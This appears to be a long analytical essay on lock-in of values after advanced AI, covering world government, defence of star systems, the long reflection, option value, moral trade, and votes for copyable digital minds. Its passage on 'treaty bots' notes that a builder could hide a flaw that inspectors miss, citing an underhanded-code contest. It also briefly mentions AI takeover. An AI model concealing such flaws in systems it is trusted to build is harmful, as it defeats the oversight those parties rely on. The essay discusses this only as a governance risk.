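Assadi cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and he says a similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%. That estimate seems too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would raise a share of 15% to about 76%. Such a country might still be able to conquer the others, but influence does not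 depend only on wealth. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Several countries' growth might also speed up at about the same time.

There is some evidence that a lead in AI would not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) suggests that, under current methods, having more money may not be enough to keep a large advantage, although a big investor could be well ahead for a while. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disputes that the company with the largest training run will end up with a monopoly, and describes a government that deliberately keeps several suppliers. These arguments are more reassuring about the AI market than about war, because a country that was well ahead for only a year could use that year to disarm everyone else.

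The leading powers might divide up the available territory and promise never to attack each other, but such a promise is hard to make binding. Assadi considers two states that agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide it 60–40 and avoid the war, but this would make the stronger state even stronger, and it could then demand more.

Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between rivals. If the two sides built one together, the more skilled side could hide a flaw that the other would miss. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, but only if the less skilled side were able to build a good enough AI.

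Even experts can miss flaws that are hidden on purpose. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write code that looked innocent to expert readers but was not. The entries were supposed to check nuclear warheads before a country dismantled them under a treaty. The winning program would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so the country could take credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Experts could at least read that program line by line, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

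A country might also bind itself without any agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country itself. Nobody would attack if everyone believed the commitment, but if a sensor gave a false alarm, the country couldn't call off its response.

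### Defending a star system

Defence might become so easy that no treaty would be needed. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken over most of the world's good land. Some still live this way. Farmers could not reach the islanders, so it didn't matter that farming supported larger armies.

MacAskill thinks other stars might offer the same protection. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If defenders always had the advantage, whoever first settled a system could keep it for ever, so how the stars were first divided would matter enormously. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, an auction would favour whoever was richest, and a committee with some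 fairer principle could still get the division wrong.

*Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) gives a physical reason why invasion would be costly. Invaders have to slow down when they arrive, and they have to bring the fuel for this with them. The rocket equation gives the amount:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / u)

Here m₀ is the ship's mass before braking, m₁ its mass afterwards, Δv the speed it has to lose, and u the speed of its exhaust. If the exhaust leaves at 3% of the speed of light, a ship travelling at 10% of the speed of light needs 28 tonnes of mass before braking for every tonne that arrives. At 20%, it needs roughly 800 tonnes. The attackers also have to accelerate all that fuel at the start of the journey.

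Distance makes a star system much harder to conquer than to destroy, because an invading force has to slow down to land and a missile doesn't. A missile fired from ten light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only 37 days after the light from its launch. An attacker could therefore demand obedience by threatening destruction. Settlers could spread out to make themselves harder to hit, but nobody knows which side would have the advantage. On Earth, castles and trenches protected defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them. At technological maturity there would be no more inventions, so any advantage either side had then could last.

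The period before anyone settles other stars may be more dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman point out that nearly all of the solar system's resources are beyond Earth, so a society that could use them might soon far outgrow the others and be able to coerce them easily. They expect societies to race to grow rather than attack each other immediately, and want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

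If defence did prove stronger than attack, the galaxy could contain thousands of societies, each with its own permanent values. This future would be very diverse but leave little room for improvement, and nobody could rescue the inhabitants of the cruellest societies. A singleton could not easily control such a galaxy by force either. Bostrom's solution was to send out only settlers who deeply wanted to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on, and to delay settlement until designers could make this reliable. The singleton would have to get the design right before launch, because it could not easily correct mistakes afterwards.

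### Lock-in escape velocity

Whether a government can reach MacAskill's "escape velocity", turning 10 secure years into 20, then 40 and so on, depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If rₖ is the risk of losing power in period k, the chance of never losing it is

P = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each one after that. The chance of lasting forever is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, that chance is zero.

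| Periods survived | Years, if periods last 10, 20, 40 and so on | Chance if the risk halves each period | Chance if the risk stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 81% | 35% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 81% | 12% |
| No limit | For ever | 81% | 0% |

Each period is twice as long as the one before, so even with a constant risk per period, the government has a 12% chance of lasting ten million years. It can last forever only if the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. A small risk that never goes away would eventually end its rule. With a risk of one in a million each year, its chance of survival would fall to half after about 693,000 years. Hanson expects any power that ruled Earth to meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, which would be a threat of this sort.

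The same arithmetic applies to open societies. Karnofsky points out that an open society keeps having chances to become closed, while a regime that wants lock-in might need only a few years to make itself permanent. If an open society has a 1% chance per century of falling to such a regime, it has about a 63% chance of falling within 10,000 years. To stay open for very long, a society would also have to keep reducing its risk.

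MacAskill thinks entrenchment could begin long before anyone has the technology to complete it. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than 200 years. If the country developed superintelligence first and then had AI enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the distant future.

He estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Events in our lifetimes would then matter a great deal, but most of the uncertainty would remain. Suppose, for simplicity, that the future will be either good or bad and that the chances are now equal. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 would typically give one of the two outcomes a probability of about 79%.

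### Votes for people who can be copied

Democracy is the usual way of keeping a powerful government under control, but it assumes that nobody can make voters at will. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers whether democracy could or should survive once people could copy themselves. If it cost $10 to run a copy for long enough to vote, a party could buy ten million loyal voters for $100 million.

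Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could duplicate themselves. We would probably change the constitution, perhaps by making people share their vote with their copies. If people could have a baby every few minutes, we might also ration births or require parents to deposit enough money for each child's needs. They argue that if such rules would be fair for humans, similar rules may be fair for digital minds. They also propose that two minds with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But they suggest that a society might limit the political power of copies made illegally, despite their equal status, to discourage people from making more.

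If all copies of a person shared one vote, no one could gain votes by making copies, but the system could become very unfair. A copy who had lived for thirty years and disagreed with her original about everything might have a thousandth of a vote. If nearly all workers were copies of a thousand people, as Hanson expects, billions of copies would share a thousand votes while biological humans had billions, and the copies could reasonably call this rule by a hereditary class.

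Limits on copying digital minds would let everyone who exists have an equal vote, but someone would have to check every computer large enough to hold a mind, and a tyrant could easily abuse that power. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using digital inspectors that report only whether a crime is taking place and then forget everything else they saw. Anyone could read the inspectors' source code. Bostrom and Shulman also want several groups in society to share control of AI police and armies, so that no single group could use them to seize power. These proposals come closest to offering a power that could stop harmful competition while still being constrained, but they would work only as long as the groups sharing control did not join forces.

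*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds Bostrom and Shulman's approach too conservative and too human-centred, like adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it doesn't fit. The criticism is reasonable for voting, which requires counting people. If one mind runs as a thousand copies that merge every evening, it is unclear how many voters there are.

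### Has humanity ever been in control?

Ben Garfinkel writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that humanity has never controlled its future, although both sides of this argument can give the impression that it does now and might lose that control. Like Assadi, he uses the example of farming, which led to large states and widespread slavery that nobody had planned. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, and larger groups tended to win. Garfinkel thinks no generation can choose the long-run future while competition or random drift remains strong.

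Garfinkel prefers to state the worries about AI more precisely. People might lose influence over their own lives, they might be unusually unhappy with the world, or they might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. One reply was that AI may be the only such chance humanity ever gets. Another was that AI could allow outcomes much further from human values than anything in the past. Garfinkel agreed that human biology has limited how far values could stray, and that AI systems need not have the same limits. So even if lack of control is nothing new, history is a poor guide to how bad an uncontrolled future could be.

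Assadi gives a way to estimate the chance that nobody will choose the future. It multiplies the probability that there will be no world government by the probability that states will then also fail to coordinate strongly, and by the probability that defence won't have a strong advantage either. If competition is bound to decide the future without any of the three, the result is the lowest probability one can give to an unchosen future, leaving aside extinction and AI takeover. With 50% at each step, it is 12.5%. For it to fall below 1%, each way of stopping competition would have to be about 78% likely, assuming the earlier ones had failed. But each could also allow somebody to make values permanent, so anyone confident that humanity will escape competition should be more worried about lock-in.

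The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that the present is a special opportunity. MacAskill's book compares history to molten glass that people can shape now but that may soon harden. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, complains that MacAskill offers no measure of how easily societies can be changed, and that MacAskill elsewhere describes the modern world as homogeneous. Surveys can show how much values have changed, but not how easily someone could have changed them in another direction. Until someone can measure that, the claim that our time is unusually open is mostly an impression.

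Schliesser also argues that technology doesn't have to make values uniform. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also let people express far more ideas. He thinks the argument for lock-in assumes world peace, because *AGI and Lock-in* describes a case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution. That is a fair criticism of the case he quotes, but a country with a decisive lead would not need anyone's agreement.

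MacAskill's main historical example is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a time of great philosophical variety in ancient China before its culture became more rigid. Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period. He thinks the absence of an empire helped so many schools to flourish, and that MacAskill should have paid more attention to institutions that prevent empires. Ideas may also stay varied without war, though. Schliesser mentions Max Weber's view that variety comes from people doing many different kinds of work, and an older view that it comes from free speech and the lack of a uniform education. A world government could allow all of these, but it could also abolish them, and its critics would have no neighbouring state to flee to.

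## The case for keeping options open, and its costs

Nobody knows whether a world government or open competition would be better, so it may be wise not to choose between them yet. More generally, a society could put off any decision that later generations could not reverse. Economists have worked out when waiting makes sense for a much smaller decision, whether to cut down a forest.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their idea with a forest that a country can either keep or clear for farming. The country knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but a country that waits and studies it can still clear it later if it finds nothing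 special. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it forever, and leaves out the possibility of deciding later. The extra value of being able to decide later is called option value. It exists even for people who don't mind taking risks, but only if waiting can teach them something.

### A choice between two value systems

The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose a society has to choose between two value systems and thinks each is equally likely to be right. A future built on the right one is worth 100 and a future built on the wrong one is worth 20 (the numbers are invented). If the society fixes one of them now, it can expect

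0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

Suppose that it could instead spend some time deliberating, at a cost of 5, and would then choose correctly 80% of the time. Waiting is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 5 = 79

However, somebody else might seize power in the meantime and impose an outcome worth 0. If the probability of this is r, waiting is worth

(1 − r) × 84 − 5

which falls below 60 once r passes about 23%. If deliberation is no better than tossing a coin, waiting is worth 55 even without this danger, because the society has paid 5 and learned nothing.

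| Chance of choosing correctly after waiting | Value of waiting if nobody seizes power | Risk of seizure above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | waiting is always worse |
| 60% | 63 | 4% |
| 70% | 71 | 14% |
| 80% | 79 | 23% |
| 90% | 87 | 29% |

Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if deliberation picks the right system more than about 56% of the time, and a society that learns slowly can tolerate very little risk while it deliberates. The argument also works only for people who admit they might be wrong, because a ruler who is certain of having the right values expects to learn nothing by waiting.

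The benefit of waiting depends on how bad the wrong values would be. If they were worth 80 instead of 20, fixing a system now would be worth 90 and waiting 91, so waiting would gain very little. Similarly, the OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rica in which option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than other questions about the forest's value, such as how much it benefits other countries.

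### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill want humanity to deliberately delay pursuing its long-term goals. In *The precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keep it there. It would then enter a long period of working out what it truly wants, which he calls the long reflection, before trying to achieve it. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021), which attacks the proposal, collects estimates of how long the reflection might take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

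In the worked example, the first stage lowers the risk of a disastrous seizure of power, and the second improves the chance of choosing correctly. The first stage has to succeed almost completely. At a risk of 1% per century, the cumulative risk passes 23% after about 2,500 years. Staying below 23% would require a risk under about 0.26% per century for a reflection of 10,000 years, and a hundredth of that for one of a million years.

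Ord lists genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt "a stunning diversity of new biological forms" among the decisions that might have to wait. Such a delay conflicts with morphological freedom, since people who want to change their bodies would have to wait, perhaps for centuries, until humanity had thought about it. But Ord asks only that humanity be fairly confident about its broad aims before each such step, so some changes could go ahead long before anyone had settled moral philosophy.

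MacAskill now prefers the more general idea of viatopia, which means roughly "by way of this place". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one proposal for what such a state could look like. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

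MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians describe a perfect society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found these utopias horrifying. Others, including the philosopher Karl Popper, would solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this will not be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once and people have to decide which matter most. He suggests aiming for things that are useful whatever a society later decides it wants, such as wealth, knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, including open options, debates that better arguments tend to win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

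These aims can conflict. A society might grow richer fastest by letting employers copy their best workers without limit, but lose much of the variety its debates depend on. The list of aims is provisional and doesn't yet set priorities among them.

### Rules that have to stay fixed

MacAskill's demand for stability leads back to the lock-in paradox, that some rules may have to be permanent to keep everything else open. Germany's constitution is a small example. Since 1949 it has forbidden amendments that would abolish democracy, because its drafters had seen the Nazis use legal powers to end it. This permanent rule protects German voters' ability to change nearly everything else.

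Such a rule helps only if the people who enforce it are less dangerous than the people it restrains. In the worked example, suppose the risk of a seizure of power is 30% without any rule. Waiting is then worth about 54, which is worse than fixing a value system now. A strong guardian reduces the risk to 5%, but may refuse to let the society ever choose, an outcome also worth 0. If the chance of that refusal is 10%, waiting is worth about 67, which is better than fixing values now. If it is 20%, waiting is worth about 59, which is slightly worse.

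A permanent rule should therefore be as narrow as possible. A rule that protects elections and free speech gives its guardians a limited job, and outsiders can check whether they are doing it. A rule against "harmful changes in values" would require its guardians to judge everyone's values, which is the power the rule was meant to prevent anyone from having.

### Hanson's attack

Hanson thinks nobody could hold a long reflection without turning into such a guardian. He points out that irreversible change is common and mostly comes from many small choices that happen to go the same way. For example, whole cities came to depend on cars because millions of people bought them, without anyone deciding on that outcome, and rebuilding those cities now would be enormously expensive. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing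 nuclear war does.

He also expects the wait to change people. They would get used to a static world of philosophical discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and the reflection might go on forever. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly wonders why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

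One answer is that a long reflection need not prevent every change that is hard to undo. A city built around cars causes problems, but its residents can still debate them and slowly rebuild it. Ord is concerned with steps that could settle a large part of the future permanently. This answer is less convincing for digital minds, because small private choices could produce such changes. If thousands of employers each copied the workers who suited them best, a few types might make up most of the population before anyone made a decision that seemed important. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to supervise those employers.

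In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction or a society of emulations whose values had drifted under economic pressure, and added that most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries. Hanson answered that he would prefer an unrestrained society of emulations to a reflection that never ended, and doubted that the restraints people chose after a long reflection would improve such a society. They disagree partly because Hanson sees much to value in a world of emulations that many of his readers find bleak. Another participant noted that superintelligence will probably arrive long before a reflection lasting several centuries could finish, so its conclusions might come too late to matter.

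A static society might also learn less. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not the forest was cleared. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, which botanists can study as it stands, but much less so for ways of life, because people learn what it is like to live for 300 years, or to share memories with someone else, mainly by trying. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* similarly warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress. This objection counts against stopping everything but supports experiments that a society can reverse, which MacAskill also favours.

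### What waiting costs

Delay could lose much more or much less than the 5 points in the example, depending on whose interests count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion biological humans could live around each of its roughly ten trillion stars, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. With digital minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

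Bostrom nevertheless concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay uses up little of the time available. He calculated that reducing the risk of permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would reduce its value by 0.001%, or 0.001 points in the worked example. Even so, the highest risk of a seizure of power that the society could accept would rise only from 23% to 29%, so a delay that loses almost no value can still be a mistake if it gives somebody else time to take over.

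The conclusion changes if we count only people who already exist, because most of them will die during a long delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this view and notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If developing it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy when

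(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%.

Few people would accept such a gamble, and life expectancy is a poor guide to it. The same arithmetic would approve killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does not recommend gambling at 97%, and his fuller models allow for waiting while research makes AI safer. In the simplest of these, the best delay in years is

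t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, s is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, s is about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about nine years for a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful late, when researchers can test the finished system but before anyone uses it widely.

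These figures are about survival and medicine, and the models leave out the chance that superintelligence makes bad values permanent. The figures are a strong reason not to delay cures for ageing, but a much weaker reason to hurry decisions about who owns the galaxies, because hardly anyone alive today will die sooner if those decisions wait. A society could in principle develop the medicine and postpone the permanent choices. But superintelligence might provide the cures and the means of making values permanent at about the same time.

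Longer lives would also make waiting less risky for people alive today. Bostrom gives the example of a medical advance that is about to reduce the rate of age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year delay would then expose existing people to less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. Life extension could slow moral change because people with old opinions would live longer, but it would also give them more time to reconsider those opinions before doing anything irreversible.

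Like Hanson, Bostrom warns that a temporary halt could become permanent. Each time the agreed end date arrived, people might postpone it again. Whoever was in charge at the time might also be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of caution. Competition would normally end the delay, so he worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. A company that pauses because it is ahead of its rivals is less of a problem, since its pause ends when they catch up.

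### Whether later people would choose well

Even if nobody seizes power and the delay does little harm, the people who make the decision may make it badly. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realise how bad they are, and lack a workable moral theory. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail. A reader of Hanson's post feared that the ideas that spread best would win a long reflection, even if they were not the truest.

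If such pressures pushed people towards the wrong answer, waiting could make the outcome worse. A society that chose correctly only 40% of the time after waiting would get 47, compared with 60 from choosing at random now.

However, any doubts about our descendants' judgement should also apply to our own, since we have the same brains and less experience. Earlier generations that were sure of their ideals made mistakes that now look obvious. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats this as a reason to assume that we have "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like. But more time helps only if people keep the ability to disagree. If a government designed its citizens to approve of it, another thousand years of discussion among them would add nothing.

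Better advice may not help much either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to let each person run billions of simulations of how their views might develop over millions of years of thought, but they doubt that most people would act on the results. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that endless reflection would lead them to stop giving the partner's interests special weight, but they would still buy the present.

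### Why reflection might not bring agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that people who did reflect would agree. People with very different moral views now value health, wealth and freedom largely because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of them, their aims will start to conflict. A person who thinks only pleasure matters might want a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which would appal someone who thinks people should fulfil their ambitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral views to walkers who are still close together after each has gone ten metres from the same spot, but may not be after 100 miles.

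Enhancement could make people differ more, because some would remain human while others changed themselves into many different forms and consulted AI advisers with different training.

They expect this problem whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are not, people who start with different intuitions and different ideas of what counts as good reasoning have little reason to reach the same view. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences was best.

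Past moral progress offers limited reassurance. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and persuading, but chickens cannot do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Countries may also have adopted similar values because they wanted to trade or were under pressure. Similarly, the Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government.

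This is a good argument against expecting everyone to discover a single best future. It is weaker against Ord's hope that people will agree on the broad shape of one, since people can reject slavery or torture for many different reasons. But it also applies to the worked example, which assumes that one value system is right for the whole society. If none is, waiting may help each side understand what it wants without ever showing which side should prevail.

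### Trading instead of agreeing

People who will never agree on values can still make deals. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think that the world is better or that they have better met their obligations. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts to recycle and Annie stops littering. On the largest scale, people who want a pleasant human society could have the Milky Way and people who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted.

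Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power may do better on average by compromising than by fighting until one of them wins everything. Suppose that each of two groups values its own ideal future at 100 and the other's at 20, and that they are equally likely to win a contest for control. Each can expect 60 from the contest. If they split everything equally, each gets 50 from its own half and 10 from the other half, which is also 60. The split removes the risk of losing but doesn't raise the average. If the groups want different things, as in the example of the galaxies, a compromise might give each of them 90 or more, without requiring either to be right or to wait.

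Similar views can therefore be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two religions that each want every temple dedicated to their own god have little to trade with each other, but either could easily trade with people who care mainly about forests. Groups that all want as many resources as possible, forever, would also find few deals to make.

Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Either choice leaves him worse off, but refusing is worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that carrying out a small number of threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. They are unsure whether any legal system could reliably prevent threats while being stable and acceptable to everyone.

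Trade also protects only those values that someone with bargaining power holds. A ruler who controls everything has nobody to trade with, and minds designed to enjoy their servitude will not ask for better terms. A majority could also forbid something that matters enormously to a minority before the minority can trade for it. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Partly because of these arguments about agreement and trade, he now puts it at 5–10%.

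### Records and expiry dates

The cheapest way to keep an option open is to store what may disappear. If parents' choices made an immune gene rare, or a language lost its last speakers, stored DNA and recordings would let later people recover some of what was lost. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway stores duplicates of more than a million crop seed samples. When the war in Syria cut researchers off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates from Svalbard in 2015 and grew new plants.

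A human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, so a few dozen large hard drives could hold a million genomes. The main drawbacks are the donors' loss of privacy and the danger that a future ruler might use their DNA without consent. Storage doesn't prevent losses, but it makes genetic losses easier to reverse than cultural ones. Reviving a language from a dictionary and a thousand hours of recordings would still take a community of people who want to speak it.

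Expiry dates guard against a different danger, that AI systems will enforce a constitution or treaty forever. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Intelsat, an international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a successful precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start made it easier for countries other than the United States to join.

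Madison worried that a government that had to be renewed might lose people's respect, or lapse before anyone had agreed on a replacement. Each renewal also gives powerful groups a chance to demand more. Most seriously, protections would expire along with restrictions, so a would-be dictator could wait for the election law to lapse. Expiry dates therefore suit rules that assign property or limit what people may do, but the few rules that protect people's ability to change other rules should probably continue unless someone repeals them.

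Digital minds make it harder to choose when a law should expire. To a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human, a law that lasted Jefferson's 19 years would seem to last 19,000. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But if that amount gave fast minds 19 years of experience, the law would come up for renewal in about a week, and biological people would barely have time to read it. A mixed society would probably need calendar dates for rules that bind everyone and shorter terms for rules that bind only fast minds.

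### Enhancements that people can undo

Reversible enhancement would make it harder for parents, employers or the enhanced person to fix that person's preferences permanently. A drug that wears off is easier to reconsider than a change to an embryo's DNA, and an uploaded mind can keep an unaltered copy of its earlier self. A government could allow reversible changes freely and require more evidence, or a longer wait, for permanent ones.

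Keeping changes reversible would rule out some benefits. Preventing a disease before birth may require a permanent change, and people sometimes want a change they can't undo, as when someone with an addiction hopes never to feel the craving again. Reversal also depends on somebody maintaining the technology. When the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, it left hundreds of blind patients with devices in their eyes that it would no longer repair. A law could require makers of brain implants to publish their designs and pay into a fund for removal, but this would raise prices and probably delay some treatments.

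If a change removed a person's wish to undo it, they would still need something like a safety pact, which lets a trusted friend or an earlier copy of them step in. Such a pact takes away some of the person's control over their own mind.

### Delaying claims in space

Delaying the division of space would stop whoever got there first from keeping it forever, and stop a country from using the solar system's resources to outgrow all its rivals. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so even a short lead in collecting it could become permanent. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes that countries should need international agreement before claiming anything outside the solar system. Limits on resources within the solar system might begin only when the space economy reached 1% of Earth's.

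Delaying settlement outside the solar system is one of the best ways to keep options open. Waiting a century would lose about a ten-millionth of the value of a civilisation that could last a billion years, and nobody depends on those regions yet. Governments may also find it easier to agree on rules while most of them think large-scale settlement is far away, though for the same reason few of them take the subject seriously. Delay within the solar system would sacrifice more, because people could use its energy and materials much sooner.

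In both cases, a country that kept its promise could lose heavily to one that broke it. A single undetected launch might claim another star system, so the agreement would need inspectors in place before the technology was ready. The ban, which is meant to prevent a permanent division of space, should also have an expiry date, because without one it could block settlement forever.

### Limits on copying

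Limits on copying would slow the selection that might leave only a few kinds of mind. If the law allowed only one round of copying a year, a type with a 5% advantage would take 94 years to grow from 1% of the population to half, compared with eight years if copying were monthly. A society would then have time to notice the change and decide whether it wanted it.

Instead of limiting speed, a government could limit the share of the population copied from any one original. If the limit were 1%, the effective number of types could never fall below 100. Employers would lose only the difference in value between their favourite worker and the next best one, a much smaller loss than a ban would cause. A comparable rule for AI systems would limit the share of work done by models with the same values. Competition authorities already have some experience of limiting market shares.

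Someone would still have to decide when two minds were different enough to count as separate types, and employers would have a strong incentive to make trivial changes to the same mind so that its copies counted as different types. Any such limit would also need worldwide agreement and inspections of computers, which would require much more of the central power Hanson fears than a seed vault or an expiry date would.
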